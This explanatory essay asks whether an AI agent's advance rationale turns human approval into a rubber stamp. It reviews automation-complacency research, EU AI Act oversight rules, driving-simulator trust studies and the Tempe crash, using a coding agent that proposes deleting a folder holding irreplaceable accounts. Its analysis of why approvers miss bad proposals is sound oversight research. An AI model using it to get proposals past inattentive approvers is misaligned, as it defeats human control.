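# Does explaining an AI action in advance turn human approval into a rubber stamp?

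## What an approval request asks of a person

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as producing text. Many agents ask a person for permission before some of those actions. The request usually includes a proposal, which is the action the agent will take if the person allows it, and a rationale, which is the reason the agent gives for that action. The person who answers, called the approver, can approve or veto the proposal. Developers and regulators treat this step as a safeguard, assuming that the approver will stop bad proposals and let good ones through. Researchers have investigated whether a rationale makes the approver better at this, or only more willing to say yes, through experiments on drivers, pilots, operators of automated systems and, more recently, people who work with AI agents.

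Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free space on a company server. The agent finds a 200-gigabyte folder named "export-old" and pauses. It shows the developer a command that would delete the folder, with a one-sentence explanation that no program has opened any file in it for ninety days. The developer can press one button to approve the command, which deletes the folder within seconds, or another to reject it, in which case the agent looks for space elsewhere.

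Suppose also that the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts, which the finance department opens once a year for the auditors. The proposal is then bad, but a developer who checks the claim about ninety days will find that it is true. The developer needs a fact that is not in the request. To get it, they have to notice that this deletion deserves more care than the dozen before it, think to ask whether another copy exists, and open the folder or write to a colleague. If the colleague does not answer, the developer still has to decide whether the doubt is reason enough to refuse. All this takes time, and the developer wanted the disk space to get on with something else.

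*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same double role. While pursuing a goal, the user of an agent must also grant permissions, judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and foresee its consequences. The user has to do this from a stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results that the agent generates faster than anyone can properly review. The paper is a position paper that argues from earlier research on automation and reports no new experiment, but its description of the job fits the developer's case well.

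A person can also approve a request without doing any of this. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) separates approving an output from understanding it, and points out that a person who understands nothing can satisfy a system that only requires a yes or a no. Lumbroso's example is similar to the one above: coding agents that ask someone to approve or deny a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) when that person can't realistically assess the consequences in the time available. Lumbroso accepts that a one-word answer can follow real deliberation, provided that the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

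### Consent and exception

Engineers described arrangements of this kind long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does the whole job to a computer that does it and decides whether to tell anyone. Two levels concern approval. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. When Sheridan restated the scale in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, level 6 gave the human a restricted time to veto the action before the computer carried it out automatically.

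Aviation researchers call the two arrangements management by consent, in which the system acts only after explicit approval, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the person vetoes the action. If the developer goes to lunch without answering, the folder survives under management by consent, but under management by exception the agent deletes it when the time runs out. Management by consent is therefore safer when the approver is absent, but it gives much less protection when the approver is inattentive, because someone who presses the first button out of habit still deletes the folder.

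*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, and the reason pilots gave most often was control. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical. 78.2% of the pilots recalled an occasion when the automation had surprised them. These answers show which arrangement pilots want to work under, but finding out how many bad proposals they would stop under either one would take a different kind of study.

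### Trust, reliance and vigilance

Everyday speech blurs trust, reliance and vigilance, but the differences matter here. Trust is an attitude, here the developer's expectation that the agent's proposals are sound, and researchers commonly measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a proposal with little or no checking. Vigilance is a sustained readiness to notice a rare problem. Behaviour is the only good evidence of vigilance, since a person can sincerely report being alert and still miss the folder of accounts.

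None of these guarantees the others. A developer who has very little trust in the agent may still rely on it and approve the deletion at six in the evening with the disk full. Another developer may trust the agent and still open every folder first, because company rules require it or because of a bad experience with an earlier tool.

This can also go wrong in three ways, each of which has a term in the literature. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability justifies. If one proposal in a hundred is bad and the developer believes only one in ten thousand is, the developer overtrusts the agent, regardless of how they handle any particular request.

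Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. If a bad proposal would take one minute to undo and five to check, it is sensible to skip the check. A study that reports only how rarely people checked therefore can't establish complacency, because complacency also depends on how often the system fails and how serious the failures are.

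Automation bias is the use of a system's recommendation in place of one's own search for evidence. Like complacency, it can lead a developer to approve a request, but for a different reason. A complacent developer hardly looks at the request, while a biased one may read every word but check nothing else, taking ninety days of disuse to mean that nobody needs the files. Reading the request more carefully would help the complacent developer but do little for the biased one, who has to look for evidence elsewhere. Some writers and some legislators use "automation bias" more broadly, for over-reliance in general.

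### The four outcomes

An approval request can end in four ways, because the proposed action is either good or bad and the approver either approves or vetoes it. An action is good if the approver would want it knowing all the relevant facts, and bad otherwise. The rationale can be true and well written in either case.

| | Approver approves | Approver vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| **Good proposal** | Correct approval | False veto |
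| **Bad proposal** | Wrongful approval | Catch |

The table gives us the catch rate, which is the share of bad proposals that the approver vetoes, and the false-veto rate, which is the share of good proposals that the approver vetoes. Approval is a rubber stamp when these rates are nearly equal, because the approver is then about as likely to approve a bad proposal as a good one. The approver's answers then carry almost no information about whether a proposal is good or bad.

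The approval rate, meaning the share of all requests that the approver lets through, is much easier to obtain, but a very high rate does not prove rubber-stamping. If 10 of 1,000 requests are bad, an approver who passes everything has an approval rate of 100%, with a catch rate and a false-veto rate of 0% and so no gap between them. An approver who vetoes only the 10 bad requests has a catch rate of 100% and a false-veto rate of 0%, which is the widest possible gap, yet still has an approval rate of 99%.

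A third approver vetoes 10 requests picked at random and has about a 90% chance of catching no bad proposals. The expected catch rate and the expected false-veto rate are both 1%, so the expected gap between them is zero. The approval rate is still 99%, the same as the perfect approver's.

The general relation shows why. Write *p* for the share of proposals that are bad, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the false-veto rate. Then

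approval rate = 1 − *pC* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

When *p* is small, the catch rate *C* barely affects the approval rate. With *p* at 0.01 and no false vetoes, raising *C* from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only 0.01. The approval rate depends mostly on how people treat good proposals, which is the less worrying half of the table. The same is true of the figures companies publish on how often users of coding agents approve actions.

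An approver who vetoes everything has a gap of zero, and so does one who tosses a coin, although people wouldn't ordinarily call either a rubber stamp. The term fits best when the gap is near zero and the approver accepts nearly everything. The gap also counts every bad proposal equally. An approver who stops nine trivial mistakes but approves a tenth proposal that loses the financial accounts still has a catch rate of 90%.

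The gap is also hard to measure. An organisation can calculate the approval rate from its logs, but to measure the gap, someone has to know which proposals were bad, including approved ones that have not yet caused visible trouble. The organisation can investigate past approvals or insert seeded errors, which are deliberately bad proposals that test whether approvers catch them. Either way, the number of known bad proposals tends to be small. With only 10, each one shifts the catch rate by ten percentage points.

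The gap is a matter of rates, so it cannot classify any single approval. Lumbroso's account can, by testing whether a consequential decision comes with a condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that a third party can check. If no such condition is on record and nobody can reconstruct one, an outsider cannot tell the decision from a rubber stamp. The developer might have written "approved because the backup disk holds a second copy, otherwise refused", and a colleague could then look at the disk. Lumbroso grants that people and systems can make such conditions up, but a made-up condition can at least fail a check. Both the gap and Lumbroso's test seem necessary, since a file full of well-formed conditions would still not show how many bad proposals got through.

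### Where products and the law ask for approval

Approval steps are now common in agent products. Magical's *Human intervention and review*, a help page for one commercial agent, describes several modes that businesses can choose from. In human-in-the-loop mode, the agent recommends an action and a person approves it before it is taken. The company advises this for decisions that directly affect someone's wellbeing or safety. In supervised autonomy, the agent acts immediately and a human reviewer sees the logged decision within a set period. Magical suggests this mode for work such as supply-chain reordering, where speed matters and mistakes are recoverable. Because the reviewer learns of the action only afterwards and can at best reverse it, this mode is neither consent nor exception. Lumbroso notes a further variation, in which a second AI model vets the request or the human receives a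 summarised justification with it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an international statement of research priorities in AI safety by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). A companion report lists human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names and describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically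 or too much. This definition is broader than one limited to using a recommendation in place of a search for evidence.

Article 14 mostly does not require approval before each action. It requires that people be able to override and stop a system, which is compatible with both management by exception and management by consent. The article comes closest to requiring management by consent for remote biometric identification, such as identifying faces in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

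The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU product law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that tidies a company's server would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

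Where the article does apply, it calls only for awareness of automation bias. It does not set a rate at which reviewers must catch errors, or require anyone to measure that rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The developer's case suggests why this criticism has some force. A developer who has been trained and can define automation bias still sees the same command and the same sentence about ninety days, and still has to find out about the accounts from another source.

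## What driving simulators found about explanations given in advance

Du, Haspiel and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2019) compared explaining an action in advance with asking permission for it. In *Look who's talking now*, 32 people used a driving simulator in which a self-driving car dealt with a series of surprises on the road. In one drive, the car gave a spoken reason and then acted. In another, it gave a reason and waited for a yes or a no, as the coding agent waits for the developer. People rated the car as more trustworthy when it explained its actions in advance, but they gave it lower ratings when it also asked for permission.

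### The Michigan experiment

The simulator was a complete Nissan Versa in a laboratory, with three screens in front and one behind. Its software imitated a level 4 vehicle on SAE International's six-level scale of driving automation. At level 4, the car handles all of the driving, and the person inside does not have to watch the road. The participants were 26.9 years old on average, 11 were women, and each received $20 for a 60- to 75-minute session.

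Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, in an order that the researchers varied across participants. Every drive contained three unexpected events, which involved another road user, a police vehicle and a change of route. The drives differed in what the participant heard about these events:

- **No explanation:** the car acted without comment.
- **Explanation before:** the car gave its reason 7 seconds before acting, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
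- **Explanation after:** the car gave its reason within a second of having acted, for example "Emergency vehicle on shoulder, changed lanes."
- **Permission:** the car explained what it was about to do and, 7 seconds later, asked the driver to approve or disapprove aloud. One request was "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?" If the driver refused, the car did not act.

The permission drive looks like management by consent, but in their hypotheses the authors describe it as giving the driver a limited time to veto before the car acts automatically, which would be management by exception. They don't specify what happened if the driver said nothing.

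Du and colleagues based their predictions on uncertainty reduction theory, which communication researchers developed to explain encounters between strangers. According to the theory, people look for information that helps them predict what someone else will do, and they trust that person more as their uncertainty falls. The team therefore expected any explanation to be better than none and an early one to be better than a late one. They expected the permission drive to produce the most trust and the least anxiety, but also to require more mental work.

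They tested these predictions only with questionnaires. After each drive, participants rated their trust on seven-point scales that covered the car's competence, predictability, dependability, responsibility and reliability, as well as their faith that it would cope in future. The "preference" score was the average of their ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well eight adjectives, including "intelligent", "helpful" and "efficient", described the car. Four more adjectives, such as "fearful" and "uneasy", measured anxiety. They measured mental workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which includes questions about mental demand, effort and frustration, and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 20. At the end of the session, participants also ranked the four ways of giving information by how much they had trusted the car under each.

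The table compares the drives. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two conditions had the same effect. The researchers counted values below .05 as significant, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | Trust rating | Trust ranking | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before vs none | Before higher (*p* = .013) | Before higher (*p* < .001) | Before higher (*p* = .013) |
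| Before vs after | Before higher (*p* = .018) | Before higher (*p* < .001) | No significant difference reported |
| Before vs permission | Before higher (*p* = .04) | No significant difference (*p* = .308) | Before higher (*p* = .031) |
| Permission vs none | No significant difference reported | Permission higher (*p* < .001) | No significant difference reported |
| Permission vs after | No significant difference reported | Permission higher (*p* < .001) | No significant difference reported |

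Explanations raised trust only when they came before the action. The average of the drives with explanations before the action and those with explanations after it did not differ significantly from the silent drive in trust ratings (*p* = .482) or preference (*p* = .267).

The preference result adds less than it seems to. Two of the eight adjectives used to measure preference, "reliable" and "dependable", describe qualities that the trust questionnaire also asks about. The two scores had a correlation of 0.78, and the authors acknowledge that the scales overlap. They also list their hypothesis that people would prefer early explanations to late ones as supported, but that comparison is not among the significant ones they report for preference.

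Neither anxiety (*p* = .666) nor workload (*p* = .09) differed significantly across the four drives. Both were low throughout, with anxiety averaging 2.59 out of 7 and workload 3.50 out of 20, so an explanation had little room to reduce them. According to the paper, a simulator takes away much of the danger that would make people anxious in a real car. With 32 participants, the study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

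### Why asking permission scored lower

The permission drive contradicted the theory most clearly. Participants could refuse any of the three actions, yet they gave the car lower trust and preference scores than when it explained itself and went ahead. They also judged the car less intelligent when it asked permission than when it only explained in advance (*p* = .041). Du and colleagues suggest that drivers may have taken the question as a sign that the car couldn't decide on its own, and may also have found it tiring to keep judging situations in a limited time. Average workload was higher in the permission drive, though not significantly.

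The events may also explain some of the lost trust. Each drive had its own set of three, so the permission drive differed from the advance-explanation drive in more than the request for permission. One of its requests was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", and the researchers had told participants beforehand that the car kept its lane by sensing the lines on the road. That request showed a problem with the car's own perception, which may have reduced trust, while the messages in the advance-explanation drive were about a large vehicle, a traffic jam and a police car. The finding about intelligence is also only just significant, and it concerns one adjective out of eight.

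The rankings are harder to reconcile with the ratings, because permission ranked about as high as advance explanation and far above the other two. The authors suggest that the ranking may have captured participants' own idea of trust, whereas the questionnaire imposed a definition. The wording may also have mattered. The ranking form asked how much people had trusted the car given how it informed them, and it described the permission drive as one in which spoken input decided the vehicle's action. A participant could favour that arrangement in principle and still think the car a little less competent.

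### What the drives left untested

The experiment was designed so that every action the car took was unexpected but sensible, such as pulling over for a police car with its siren on. In the permission drives, 32 participants each received three requests for approval, and none of the 96 requests contained a bad proposal to catch.

The study included no bad proposals, so it couldn't measure how often people caught them. Even a full count of approvals and refusals would have shown only how often people refused good proposals. The paper doesn't report that count, how long people took to answer, or whether they could detect an error. A driver who approved all three proposals with their eyes shut would have been as correct as one who checked the mirrors before approving each, and the questionnaires wouldn't necessarily distinguish them.

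The instructions also gave participants little reason to check. Before training, the researchers told them that the car could drive safely on its own and handle all situations as well as an average human driver. They said that once the automated mode was on, participants would be unable to take control and would no longer need to monitor the road. Participants were also told to keep their hands off the wheel and that the goal was to evaluate the experience of each drive. The briefing therefore allowed them to approve a request to pull over without looking for the emergency vehicle. Since the car made no mistakes, doing so would not count as automation complacency.

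Du and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations would help people accept automated vehicles, so people's opinions were the right thing to measure. They chose trust, preference, anxiety and workload because researchers commonly use them to study the adoption of new technology. In University of Michigan's *It's easier to trust automated vehicles* (2019), Lionel Robert, a co-author of the study, compared the car to someone who is late for an appointment and loses less trust by phoning ahead than by apologising afterwards. The comparison is a good one for trust, but the phone call can reassure the person waiting whether or not they check the excuse.

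Drivers who report higher trust after an advance explanation may catch more bad proposals, fewer, or the same number, so the trust result alone doesn't establish how well they supervise. Trust could even reduce checking. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, drivers with higher trust paid less attention to monitoring. To measure the effect on the catch rate, the Michigan researchers would have needed to include deliberate errors, such as a request to pull over for an emergency vehicle when the road behind was empty. They could then have compared how often people refused with and without a stated reason.

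### The pilot and the follow-up surveys

In *Explanations and Expectations*, an earlier report from the same group, Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018) described the first eight participants in a study with the same four conditions. Trust averaged 5.9 out of 7 with an explanation in advance and 5.6 in each of the other three drives. The permission drive had the lowest anxiety, at 2.6 compared with 3.1 with no explanation, but also the highest mental load. None of the differences was significant, and the researchers drew no conclusions from them. Because they presented the results as preliminary, the eight may well be among the 32 participants in the later paper, so their scores shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

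Haspiel and colleagues classed the simulated car as level 3 and made the driver responsible for monitoring the environment, whereas the 2019 paper describes a level 4 car and a driver with no such duty. The earlier report also mentions that the simulator had a four-camera eye tracker, which recorded gaze and blinks, and a wearable sensor for heart rate and skin conductance. The eye tracker could have recorded whether people looked at the road before they approved an action, but the earlier report presents no results from either device, and the 2019 paper reports only attitudes.

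*Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Effects of Explanations on Drivers' Trust* (Robert, Du and Yang, 2022), by three of the 2019 experiment's authors, tested the same four conditions in an online survey. Its 118 participants, who came from different cultural backgrounds, watched videos of automated driving. Participants from higher-context cultures, where people rely more on the situation and less on explicit words to convey meaning, reported more trust in the car and a stronger preference for it, but only when it gave explanations. The difference was especially large when the car also asked for permission, so the lower scores for permission in the 2019 experiment may depend partly on who took part. As in that experiment, trust, preference and anxiety were all self-reported.

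Another Michigan experiment, *Drivers' Age and Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2021), divided 40 participants into three age groups to test whether the effect of explanations on trust and anxiety varies with age. Researchers are still studying when a car should speak. In *When2Talk* (2026), a study of in-car agents that start conversations unprompted, participants filled in questionnaires about individual events and whole blocks of the study, mostly on seven-point agreement scales.

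### Warning, action and reason

An advance explanation in the Michigan experiment warned the driver that something was about to happen, named the action and gave the reason for it. No drive had the car announce only "Slowing down" 7 seconds ahead, without a reason. Even the gain in trust may therefore have come more from the warning than from the reason, and other simulator studies have tried to separate the two.

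*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested explanations given in advance with 64 Stanford students aged 18 to 27. The students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, in a simulator that braked automatically when a collision was imminent. About a second before it braked, one group heard the action ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing. The first message resembles an approval request that gives no rationale, and the second resembles one that doesn't state the proposed action, although the students couldn't veto the braking.

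On the questionnaires, students who heard a reason rated the car higher on an index made up of "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". Students who heard only the reason felt most positive while driving, and those who heard both the action and the reason felt least positive. The simulator logged collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last of these differed significantly. Students who heard only the action ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among students who did not hear the action, adding the reason made no difference.

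The message people liked least went with the safest driving, which is a good reason not to treat preference as a stand-in for safety. The road-edge result is weaker than it looks, because it was the only significant one of six measures. It also concerns how well the students steered, not whether they would have noticed the car braking for no reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" on its own encouraged drivers to sit back because the car seemed to have taken charge. If that is right, a bare announcement can make people more passive and a reason can counteract it, but this was the researchers' interpretation and they did not measure it.

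*Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021), a German simulator study, tested early warnings and explanations separately and together. The 23 participants played a puzzle game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the critical moment told them to take over. In one condition they heard only the beep. In the others they also heard either a general warning 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation straight after it, or an early warning that included the explanation. The explanations described a hazard ahead, such as a red car that kept changing lanes and whose driver might be ill or drunk.

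Thirteen of the 23 drivers ranked the early warning with an explanation first, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. But the early warning without an explanation did almost as well, with an average rank of 1.87 against 1.70, and the difference was not significant (*p* = .648). Both did significantly better than an explanation given after the beep. In interviews, eight people said the combined message took too long or contained too much, and one preferred the plain warning because it let them form their own idea of the situation. These drivers mainly valued the extra time, though a larger group might have shown some benefit from the explanation as well. The researchers had planned for 48 participants before the pandemic closed their university.

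As in Michigan, the rankings showed much clearer differences than the questionnaires. Trust scores did not differ significantly between the four conditions, and the feeling of time pressure was the only workload score that did. All these outcomes were self-reported. Wiehr and colleagues filmed the handovers but did not report how quickly or how well people took over, and they recommended that future studies use measures closer to safety than to trust.

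Other studies of advance messages are consistent with the Michigan result. Koo, Shin and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations*, tested a spoken alert before automatic braking and found that it strongly affected how drivers felt and how they responded to the car. According to Du and colleagues' summary, the alert reduced anxiety and increased drivers' sense of control, their alertness and their preference for the car. Of these outcomes, alertness seems closest to vigilance, but drivers probably rated their own alertness, given the study's emphasis on subjective experience. If so, the finding doesn't show whether they would have noticed a rare problem. In Forster, Naujoks and Neukum's (2017) *Increasing anthropomorphism and trust in automated driving functions by adding speech output*, participants gave higher ratings for trust,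 usability and human-likeness to an interface that announced and explained the car's next action aloud than to interfaces that did not.

Explanations given later had less effect. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) studied drivers whom the car had asked to take over, and told some of them why afterwards. Du and colleagues report that the explanation did not significantly raise trust, although the drivers felt they understood the system and the takeovers better. Both measures are self-reported, and a driver may feel they understand a system without being able to predict when it will fail.

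Du and colleagues use these results to argue that timing explains why earlier studies disagreed: explanations raised trust when they came before the action but not when they came after it. This is plausible, but the comparison between studies is weak evidence. Körber's drivers heard why they had to take over, which differs from hearing why the car is about to slow down. Du and colleagues also cite Koo's experiment with the 64 students as a negative result in their introduction and as a positive one in their discussion. Their own experiment is better evidence because it compares the timings directly.

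A few studies of takeovers have compared drivers' opinions with their awareness or reactions. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) found in an online test with 225 people that abstract information about the situation improved subjective scores but not objective awareness of it. In *The effects of continuous driving-related feedback on drivers' response to automation failures* (Cohen-Lazry, Borowsky and Oron-Gilad, 2017), drivers who heard a running commentary looked at the road more often but reacted no faster when the automation failed.

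### When the explanation is wrong

In all the experiments on advance messages described so far, the reasons were true. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested false ones, though they gave the explanations at the moment of the action rather than in advance. They showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Each person watched nine situations in three versions that differed only in the explanation. The first explanation was accurate, the second gave the right action but the wrong reason, and the third got both wrong. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the second version said it was braking for a cyclist, and the third said it was merging right for a cyclist.

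After each video, participants rated their comfort with relying on the car, their satisfaction with the explanation and their confidence in the car's driving, all from 0 to 10. They also said whether they would rather rely on an automated vehicle or take control themselves in that situation.

| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
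| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The fall in confidence is the most interesting result because the car drove equally well every time. People had less confidence in the driving because the explanation was wrong. Most of the fall occurred even when the car named its action correctly and only the reason was wrong. If these viewers could have vetoed actions, some might have rejected good ones because of a false rationale, which would have raised the false-veto rate. The study can only suggest this, since all four outcomes were self-reported and the choice to take control was hypothetical.

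Participants were also less willing to rely on the car in situations they thought more dangerous, but more willing in those they thought harder to drive. The second tendency would be undesirable in an approver, who would defer to the system most readily on the hardest decisions. This evidence also comes from stated preferences.

Spotting the errors was probably easier here than it would be for most approvers. The viewers could see that what the explanation called a cyclist was a pedestrian, and they watched each situation three times with different explanations. Kaufman and colleagues point out that ordinary people can judge driving but not, for example, a medical diagnosis. The developer with the 200-gigabyte folder can't see that auditors need it.

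The developer's problem, a bad action with a true reason, is also the reverse of the one in the videos, where viewers saw a good action with a false reason. In three of their original 27 situations, the researchers discovered that the car had driven badly by exceeding the speed limit, crossing the centre line in a turn or failing to yield properly. They removed these from the analysis, which made sense because they wanted to vary the explanation while the driving stayed good, but these were the only situations in which a viewer could have heard an accurate explanation of bad driving.

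## Why trust ratings do not show whether someone is watching

A few driving studies measured trust and also recorded where people looked and whether they hit anything. Before the drive, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave one group introductory information meant to raise their trust in the car and another group information meant to lower it. The 40 participants then took a 17-minute motorway drive at SAE level 3, where the car drives but the person may have to take over. Between events they had an unrelated task to do, which let the researchers see how they divided their attention. In one event, the driver had to take over to avoid a collision.

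The drivers whose trust the researchers had raised looked less at the road and the instruments, and more at the unrelated task. In the critical event, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. People who reported more trust also spent less time looking at the road.

This pattern fits the warnings about overtrust, and it is better evidence than a simple correlation because the researchers created the difference in trust themselves. But the introductions probably also changed what drivers thought the car could do and when they would have to step in, so trust may not have been the only thing that differed. The two groups' trust ratings were only moderately far apart, and nobody could have predicted from them that one group would have six collisions and the other none.

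Helldin and colleagues (2013) found a different pattern when they showed drivers how uncertain the automation was. In a simulated drive through snow with 59 participants, one group had a display of seven bars on the instrument panel showing how well the car could cope. These drivers trusted the system less than drivers without the bars and spent more time on things other than the road, but they took over faster when they needed to. Presumably they could look away more and still respond faster because the bars showed them when to look up. A researcher who judged the drivers only by their glances at the road would have wrongly concluded that the group with the bars was less ready to take over.

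In another simulator experiment, a symbol told drivers when the automation was uncertain. Compared with drivers who had no symbol, they kept a longer time to collision when the automation failed and understood better that it could fail, yet they rated their trust higher. Drivers in *Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study, adjusted their behaviour to several displayed levels of uncertainty. Showing uncertainty helped in both of the experiments that tested takeovers or failures, but trust fell in one and rose in the other. A designer who relied on trust ratings would have dropped the display after one experiment and kept it after the other.

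Chouchane (2026), in *Trust rises, attention falls*, tested 55 first-time users of level 2 automation in a simulator. This automation steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Trust rose over the session in all three groups, which received minimal instruction, a briefing on what the system could do, or a briefing on its limits. In the minimal-instruction group, average trust rose from 58.5 to 68.0. People whose trust rose more also tended to report more mind-wandering, but the correlation was only 0.30, so the change in trust accounted for about 9% of the variation in mind-wandering. Both measures were self-reported, and participants estimated their mind-wandering after the drive.

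The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, but they did differ in how quickly they took over when the lead car braked suddenly. People briefed on the system's capabilities reacted faster than people briefed on its limits. In this case, trust ratings did not reflect a difference in readiness. The result also suggests that warning users about a system's faults may not be enough on its own.

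### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Glances at the road show attention more directly than a questionnaire does, but they can also mislead. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested 106 Volvo employees in a real car on a Swedish test track. The car drove itself almost perfectly for half an hour behind another vehicle, which then swerved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary dummy car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds away.

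In the first of three experiments, the researchers simply told 30 drivers to supervise the car, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight. The longest glance lasted 39.6 seconds, with the driver looking at the centre of the steering wheel. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

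The researchers then tried to fix this. In the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility to supervise, and received warnings on the instrument panel when they looked away too long. In the third, the car no longer braked. The 60 drivers in that experiment also had classroom training about a week beforehand, where they were told explicitly that the car would not react to certain obstacles, and half of them had to keep their hands on the wheel.

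The reminders limited how long drivers looked away, and in the second experiment nobody did so for more than eight seconds at a time. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the second and third experiments crashed while looking at the object they hit. The training seems to have made little difference, since 5 of 16 drivers crashed in the second experiment and 16 of 60 in the third.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers to see what happened in the last seconds. After the event, each driver had rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had trusted the car to handle it. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between did.

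High-trust and low-trust drivers seem to have noticed the obstacle at about the same time. They could see it briefly from the top of a rise before the vehicle ahead hid it again, and the typical driver in both groups showed a first sign of surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching it. But the median low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for the median high-trust driver. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. Of the 30 drivers who had to do so, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

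According to an analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They were looking, and most of them probably saw the obstacle, but they wrongly concluded that it was the car's job to avoid it. An approver can make the same mistake by reading a proposal to delete a folder and assuming that the agent had checked for a second copy.

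Every driver who crashed gave a high trust rating, but 25 of the 46 drivers who gave one avoided the obstacle, so a high rating was a poor predictor of a crash. A more serious problem is that drivers gave the ratings after they had crashed or swerved. Someone who has just steered around a garbage bag has an obvious reason to report that they did not trust the car to do it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association and don't claim that trust caused the crashes.

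Another analysis of the same drivers found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Gaze over thirty minutes may therefore give some indication of how engaged someone is, even though gaze in the last few seconds does not show whether they will act.

The test track weakens these results somewhat. An experimenter sat in the back, there was no other traffic, and the obstacles were soft. Some drivers said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. They might have behaved differently on a public road.

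### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and Uber employed an operator to watch the road from behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because of a personal phone. It lists Uber's ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency among the contributing causes.

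The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Its designers had also ruled out emergency braking that would only make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator to intervene. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

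A camera facing the driver's seat had recorded the whole trip. The operator spent nearly a third of it looking down towards the phone, which was streaming a television show. Earlier that evening, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds at a time.

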